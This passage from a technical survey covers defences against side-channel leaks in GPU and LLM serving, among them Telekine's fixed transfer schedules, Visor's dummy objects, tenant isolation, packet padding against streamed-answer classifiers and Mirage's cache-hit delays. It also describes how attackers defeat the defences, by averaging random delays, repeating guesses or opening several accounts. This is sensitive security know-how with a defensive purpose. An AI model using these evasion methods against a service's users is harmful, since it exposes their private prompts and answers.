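Suppose a program copies an image to the GPU and then classifies it. Telekine assigns the image a buffer and a tag, say 17. Before the classifier, it launches a small kernel that keeps checking the buffer until tag 17 appears and then moves the image into place. The classifier can't start until this kernel finishes. After the classifier, another small kernel writes the result to a second buffer with its own tag. The user's computer isn't notified when the result is ready, so it copies the second buffer back at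 each scheduled time until the right tag arrives. The host sees the same kind of encrypted copy each time, whether or not the result is ready.

The GPU must also accept launches that do nothing, and it must not interrupt the CPU when a kernel finishes or run other customers' work at the same time. Hunt and colleagues again used ordinary AMD GPUs and simulated part of the encryption overhead in the relay.

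### What Telekine costs and leaves visible

The tests used a schedule that sent 1 MB in each direction every 30 milliseconds, or about 33 MB a second each way. Training three image-recognition networks took 10% to 22% longer than on an unprotected machine with its own GPU. The table shows how the running time, measured over a simulated 1 Gb/s link with a 10-millisecond round trip, grew as Hunt and colleagues added each part of the system.

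| Network | Program moved away from the GPU | With encryption | With the fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 1.10× | 1.15× | 1.19× |
| InceptionV3 | 1.06× | 1.07× | 1.10× |
| DenseNet | 1.13× | 1.16× | 1.22× |

More than half of each slowdown came from running the program at a distance from the GPU, while the schedule added only 3 to 6 percentage points. Training suits a fixed schedule because it uses data steadily. Training ResNet used about 20 MB of images a second, enough to fill most of the slots in a schedule of 33 MB a second. When the round trip to the GPU took 50 milliseconds, the same training took 30% to 109% longer than on the unprotected machine.

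The overhead for inference depends heavily on how many images the GPU processes at once. The table gives the time in milliseconds for a batch to pass through ResNet.

| Images in the batch | Real link, unprotected | Real link, Telekine | Simulated link, unprotected | Simulated link, Telekine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 200 | 20 | 273 |
| 8 | 69 | 241 | 42 | 270 |
| 64 | 462 | 481 | 233 | 389 |
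| 256 | Not tested | Not tested | 988 | 1,195 |

On the real link, between Austin and Dallas, Telekine made batches of 64 images 0% to 8% slower across the three networks, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On the simulated link, the same batches were 52% to 67% slower. The slowdown was smaller on the real link partly because the comparison system took twice as long there as on the simulated link. For a single image, the slowdown on the real link was 6.6 to 10 times, so a service that answers one user at a time would be slowed far more than 0% to 8%.

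Much of the cost can be calculated from the transfer schedule. In one test, a program sent 16 MB to the GPU, computed for a set time and received 16 MB back. At the scheduled rate of 1 MB every 30 milliseconds, the two transfers take 0.96 seconds in total. With 0.14 seconds of computation, the program takes 1.1 seconds, nearly 8 times as long as the computation alone. With 4.4 seconds of computation, the transfers add 22%. Hunt and colleagues measured almost exactly these slowdowns.

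A host can still tell the category of a user's work from the schedule. The schedule for machine learning sent 512 kernel launches every 15 milliseconds, while the one for graph algorithms sent 32. All three image networks used the same schedule, so it didn't reveal which one was training. Users who want to hide the category can choose a more general but slower schedule.

The host can also see how long the whole job takes, which for a language model shows roughly how long the answer is. A user could hide it by continuing the dummies for a set time after each answer.

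Information could also leak because the GPU has to encrypt each outgoing copy. If the program's kernels keep the GPU busy, the encryption may start late and delay the copy. Hunt and colleagues didn't see this delay in their tests and think it would be hard to exploit. They measured Telekine's speed but didn't repeat the image attack against it, so the case for its security depends on its design.

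Protecting models split across several GPUs would need further work. Telekine sends data between two GPUs through the user's computer. With this protection, graph algorithms on two GPUs ran 38% to 41% slower. Direct NVLink copies would be much faster, but they would need their own fixed schedule.

### Padding the objects in a video frame

Visor, a system by Poddar and colleagues, protects video analysis by hiding how many moving objects the CPU passes to the GPU. The operator sets public limits on the number and size of objects in a frame, and Visor adds dummy objects to reach the maximum number. With a limit of five, four frames containing 0, 0, 2 and 3 objects would each produce five encrypted crops, so only 5 of the 20 crops would be real.

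Sending the dummy crops adds little overhead because the connection between CPU and GPU has spare capacity in this application. Classifying them would take a lot of computation, so Visor runs the neural network on as few of them as it can. It must also hide this saving, because if the GPU finished early whenever a frame held few real objects, a host that could time its work would still learn how many there were.

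A higher limit on objects per frame wastes more transfers, but a lower one makes it more likely that a frame will have more objects than the system can send on time. The host can also use the limit to guess how busy the scene is, since a camera with a limit of 50 probably overlooks a busier place than one with a limit of 5.

Visor as a whole runs 2 to 6 times slower than an unprotected system. That figure includes the effect of rewriting the video decoder and the other CPU programs so that the memory addresses they use don't depend on the picture, so it doesn't isolate the slowdown from the dummy objects. The proofs cover those addresses but not timing, so the fixed pattern of transfers is a sensible but unproven defence against timing attacks.

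### A fixed rate for an offloaded model

Language models that keep their weights in host memory move far more data than the image networks in the Telekine tests. Hunt and colleagues suggest 4 MB in each direction every 6 milliseconds as an example of a faster schedule, which is about 0.67 GB a second each way. Song and colleagues ran a 14-billion-parameter model that fetched 58 GB of weights a second, 87 times the one-way rate of that schedule. The model produced about three tokens a second, so each token required roughly 19 GB of transfers.

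The table shows the calculated effect of different fixed rates on this model, assuming that only fetching weights limits its speed. The third rate is the speed that Asad and Grunseid measured for encrypted copies to a Blackwell GPU.

| Fixed rate towards the GPU | Time per token | 256-token answer | Data sent every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.033 GB/s (Telekine's tests) | 9.5 minutes | 40 hours | 0.12 TB |
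| 0.67 GB/s (4 MB every 6 ms) | 28 seconds | 2 hours | 2.4 TB |
| 9.41 GB/s (encrypted copies) | 2 seconds | 8.6 minutes | 34 TB |
| 58 GB/s (the model's own rate) | 0.33 seconds | 1.4 minutes | 209 TB |

A schedule at the model's own rate adds almost no delay, but it must keep sending dummy transfers when nobody is using the model, or the host can see when each answer starts and ends. If the model is busy for six minutes in every hour, 90% of the transfers are dummies. An epoch scheme, which allows a few changes of rate at set times, would waste fewer transfers but leak a small, known amount of information.

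Encryption may be a bigger obstacle than the fixed schedule. At 9.41 GB/s, the model would run about six times slower than it did, even without any attempt to hide its timing. It would also use the connection almost continuously while generating, so a fixed schedule at that speed would add little delay.

A model that fits in GPU memory needs a very different schedule. If it generates 50 tokens a second and sends each one back as a few bytes, a slot every 6 milliseconds would delay each token by 3 milliseconds on average, and 70% of the slots would carry dummies. Slots of 4 MB would be far larger than needed, while 4 KB slots would use only 0.67 MB a second. Hiding the timing of output tokens on PCIe could therefore take little bandwidth, provided the dummies continue after the answer ends.

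In tests by Lin and colleagues on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, the GPU fetched about 27 experts per token because it already held the others it needed. A server could hide the number of fetches in each layer by always making two, with dummies where the GPU needed fewer. Across the model's 32 layers, that would be 64 fetches per token, or about 2.4 times as much traffic. The fetches would also have to start at fixed times, because the gaps between them could still depend on the text.

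### Separating customers who share a machine

A co-tenant sees only the delays that other customers cause, so an operator can stop these attacks by reducing contention, without hiding the transfers. Placing two customers on different memory controllers removed almost all of the signal Song and colleagues used, cutting the rise in the attacker's read time from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. The ranges didn't overlap in 40 pairs of measurements for each arrangement. With the attacker on the other socket, the rise fell from 381 nanoseconds to 0.3.

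This defence needs no dummy traffic, but it limits where an operator can put customers. The test server had six GPUs and two sockets, and the experiment treated each socket's memory as a separate location. If each socket can safely hold only one customer, the server can hold only two customers, even if each customer needs just one GPU. A program may also run more slowly if its data must be stored in memory attached to the other socket. Song and colleagues didn't measure either effect.

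They also tested a defence called footprint flattening, which works when customers share a controller. The victim writes to extra memory pages so that the total number of pages written is the same for every secret. The table shows how well an attacker could distinguish a victim that used few pages from one that used many. The adaptive attacker retrained after the defence was in place.

| Padding | Original attacker (larger of AUC and 1 − AUC) | Adaptive attacker (balanced accuracy) |
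|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 64 MiB | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 256 MiB | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Two identical victims, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.49 |

When the victim kept accessing 256 MiB of memory, neither attacker did better than when there was nothing to distinguish. The sample was small, about 33 trials per condition, and the 95% interval for the adaptive attacker was 0.35 to 0.56. These memory accesses use bandwidth. Song and colleagues haven't measured the effect on speed or energy use and don't claim that the effect is small.

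Flattening might not stop the attack on answer lengths. That attack measures how long the writes continue, whereas this test hid only how many pages the victim used. To hide an answer's length, the victim would have to keep writing between answers, and to do so at a constant speed because bandwidth affects the signal once the number of pages is large.

An operator can use time-division multiplexing on shared PCIe connections, which gives each customer fixed turns. Nobody else may use a customer's turn, even if the customer has nothing to send, so one customer's traffic can't delay another's. With two customers, each gets half the link, so a 16 MB copy that takes 0.64 milliseconds on an otherwise idle 25 GB/s link would take about 1.3 milliseconds, whether or not the other customer was active.

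Ali, Abdul Khaliq and Khan, in *Characterization of mitigation schemes against timing-based side-channel attacks on PCIe hardware*, compared fixed turns with two alternatives. The first injects noise into the link. They concluded that this is inadequate in practice, because they overcame it with differential signalling, in which the receiver compares two measurements so that noise affecting both cancels out. The second is an oblivious algorithm, which makes the program behave the same way for all data. It performed worse than fixed turns on a machine-learning workload at every level of PCIe traffic they tried, probably because an oblivious program has to do the most work any input might need, while fixed turns leave the program unchanged.

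Isolation can have little effect on speed when a connection has spare capacity. Ali, Sahni and Khan (2023) found in *Characterization of Timing-based Software Side-channel Attacks and Mitigations* that isolating programs on the network between a processor's cores, either by location or by giving them fixed turns, slowed graph and machine-learning workloads by only 2% to 3%. The slowdown would probably be much greater on a PCIe link carrying offloaded weights, because the model can use all the bandwidth it gets. Fixed turns also don't protect against a hostile host, which can see which turns a customer uses.

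### Changing the packets of a streamed answer

A provider can't control who watches its network traffic, so it has to change the packets it sends. McDonald and Bar Or tested three ways of doing this against their classifier for questions about money laundering. The scores are again areas under the precision-recall curve.

| Defence | Effect on packet sizes | Effect on packet times | Score before | Score after |
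|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds random text to each packet | None intended | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching five tokens | Hides individual token lengths | Hides the gaps within each batch | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | Adds fake packets of realistic sizes | Adds fake packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% |

All three rows concern GPT-4o mini, which Microsoft hosted for the padding test and OpenAI hosted for the other two. The defences were less effective for this model than for a typical one. McDonald and Bar Or tested padding on new traffic from Microsoft's service, but simulated the other two defences by altering recorded traffic.

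Batches of at least five tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models in the simulation. However, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about four to 18 tokens at a time and still leaked. Users also notice batching. At 50 tokens a second with batches of five, the first words appear after 100 milliseconds instead of 20, and the text arrives in small bursts.

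Packet injection lets the text stream normally but uses two to three times as much traffic. It sends fake packets at randomly varied intervals, about twice as often as real ones. Scores for attacks using only timing fell by 3 to 8 percentage points on most models. On Microsoft's GPT-4.1 nano, for example, the score fell from 83.6% to 75.9%, but it barely changed on Gemini 1.5 Flash (82.2% to 81.7%) or Mistral Large (64.4% to 64.6%). Scores for attacks using only size sometimes fell further, as on Grok 3 mini, where the score went from 90.0% to 72.1%.

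Injecting fake packets probably hides timing less well because the real packets still leave at the same times. A burst of predictable tokens still produces a burst of traffic, with some extra packets mixed in. The stream also lasts as long as before unless the server keeps sending fake packets after the answer ends.

Providers have mostly chosen random padding. Cloudflare added it in March 2024 in response to the attack by Weiss and colleagues, and OpenAI, Mistral and Microsoft followed between August and October 2025. Some providers declined to act or didn't reply. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already batching tokens. McDonald and Bar Or think they did this to send fewer packets, not for security.

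Padding doesn't affect the timing leak, but McDonald and Bar Or believe the attack is probably no longer a practical risk once padding is used. However, the score with padding is still high, at 92.9%. They also don't estimate how precise an attacker would be if only one padded conversation in 10,000 were about the topic, which would test their belief better.

Sending packets of one size at a fixed rate would hide timing much better, but it would use more bandwidth and delay the text. McDonald and Bar Or also describe NetShaper, which adjusts packet sizes and times at regular intervals. It uses differential privacy to set a mathematical limit on how much the traffic can depend on a secret. They didn't test NetShaper on language models.

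### Disguising cache hits

Padding packets does not prevent a quick first token from revealing that another customer recently sent the same text. In the tests in *Mirage*, giving each customer a separate cache reduced the success of three published attacks to 1% or less. It also raised the typical time to the first token by about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model, because the server had to process shared text again for each customer.

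Mirage keeps the shared cache and delays answers only when someone appears to be probing it. An attacker trying to complete "My account number is" has to send many different endings, which an ordinary user rarely does. For each customer, Mirage counts the different endings sent after a sensitive beginning. The main configuration allows one ending, and a second different ending puts that beginning into lockdown for that customer.

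During lockdown, Mirage holds back the first token until a time by which it would have been ready for about 97% of recent uncached prompts. If that time is 160 milliseconds, a cached answer ready at 33 milliseconds waits 127 more, and an uncached one ready at 150 waits 10 more. Mirage delays the rest of the answer by the same amount, so the tokens don't arrive in a burst. The GPU can work on other requests in the meantime. If an attacker sends several guesses together, Mirage also releases the answers in random order.

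Its formal guarantee concerns δ, the total variation distance between the distributions of first-token times for hits and misses during lockdown. This is the most that the probability of any event can differ between the two distributions. For one request, even a test that uses the times of all the tokens can have a true positive rate at most δ above its false positive rate. The request also reveals at most δ bits about whether the text was cached. The proof depends on three assumptions.

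1. The operator has marked the beginning of the prompt as sensitive, all the attacker's guesses count towards the same total, and lockdown has started.
2. To someone who knows when the first token arrived, the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing more about whether there was a hit.
3. δ is as small as the operator thinks it is.

The third assumption is the hardest to check. About 3% of uncached answers take longer than the chosen delay and can still be recognised as misses, so δ is unlikely to be exactly zero. *Mirage* estimates δ at about 0.06, using a classifier that combined 20 measurements and reached an AUC of 0.53. A better classifier might find a larger difference, so 0.06 is not an upper limit.

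The guarantee also weakens when an attacker measures the same guess repeatedly. For R measurements, the limit on the attacker's advantage becomes 1 − (1 − δ)ᴿ. If δ were 0.06 for a single measurement, the limit for 20 would be 0.71, which would rule out very little. In the experiment, the estimated advantage from all 20 measurements together was only 0.06, so the experiment is stronger evidence than the formula for an attacker who can repeat a guess.

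In the tests, Mirage reduced the success rates of the three attacks to at most 0.4%. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 59% and 92% of the time on the 14-billion-parameter model. An ordinary first visit to sensitive text took 150 ms with Mirage and 149 ms without it, while requests during an attack took 418 ms. Delaying every sensitive request would have raised the time for an ordinary first visit to 417 ms. On a busy server, Mirage also handled about 1.6 times as many requests as separate caches did.

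Mirage answers a user's first guess without delay, which leaves some secrets exposed. An attacker who wants to know whether one particular account number is in the cache needs only that guess. An operator can remove this exception, but then every sensitive request takes the full delay. Mirage also counts each logged-in user's guesses separately, so an attacker with ten accounts would seem to get ten guesses without delay. It pools anonymous users into one count so that they can't gain guesses by opening new connections.

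After two quick guesses, lockdown ends if the attacker waits about 138 seconds before guessing again. *Mirage* argues that the cache may drop the victim's text if the attacker keeps waiting. This depends on how busy the server is, and a server that also stores its cache on disk may keep the text much longer. The defence doesn't hide the number of tokens in an answer or stop hardware side channels, so a co-tenant could still time the memory traffic.

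### Why random delay becomes less effective

Mirage could have added a random delay to each answer, which would be simpler. Random delays make a single measurement less reliable, but an attacker with many measurements can average them. If the delays are independent with standard deviation σ, the average of n measurements has standard deviation σ/√n, so taking 100 times as many measurements reduces the noise to a tenth.

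Even one streamed answer can supply hundreds of timing measurements. Suppose a model takes 20 milliseconds per token for one type of work and 22 for another. To disguise the difference, the server adds a random wait before each token, with a mean of 30 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 10. An observer who knows these figures averages the gaps between tokens and guesses the type of work from whether the result is closer to 50 or 52 milliseconds. The table assumes the waits follow a normal distribution.

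| Gaps averaged | Noise in the average | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | 54% |
| 25 | 2 ms | 69% |
| 100 | 1 ms | 84% |
| 400 | 0.5 ms | 98% |

The random waits add about 12 seconds to a 400-token answer and hide almost nothing from an observer who times the whole answer. Sending every token after exactly 22 milliseconds would add at most 0.8 seconds and make the timing of the two types identical. To keep the observer's accuracy at 54% with 400 gaps, the server would need 20 times as much random variation, which would require much longer waits.

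Random padding has a similar weakness. If each packet gets between 0 and 31 random bytes, the padding on 400 packets totals about 6,200 bytes, with a standard deviation of 185. The observer can subtract 6,200 and estimate the length of the whole answer fairly well, although each token's length is hidden. This may partly explain why the padded traffic still leaked in *Whisper Leak*.

Repeating measurements can make a timing attack more accurate. On an unprotected server, a classifier in *Mirage* distinguished cache hits from misses with an AUC of 0.807 after 10 measurements and 0.962 after 20. If the noise were normally distributed and the attacker only averaged the measurements, the √n rule would give an AUC of about 0.89 after 20 measurements. The classifier may have done better because it also used the fastest times and several other statistics.

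Averaging doesn't remove slow drift like that in the memory experiments, because drift affects neighbouring measurements in the same way. It also works only if the secret stays the same across measurements, so random delay could still help to protect a photograph that a user submits only once. Random delay gives much less protection to a system prompt that thousands of requests share, or to a model that uses the same layers for every answer.
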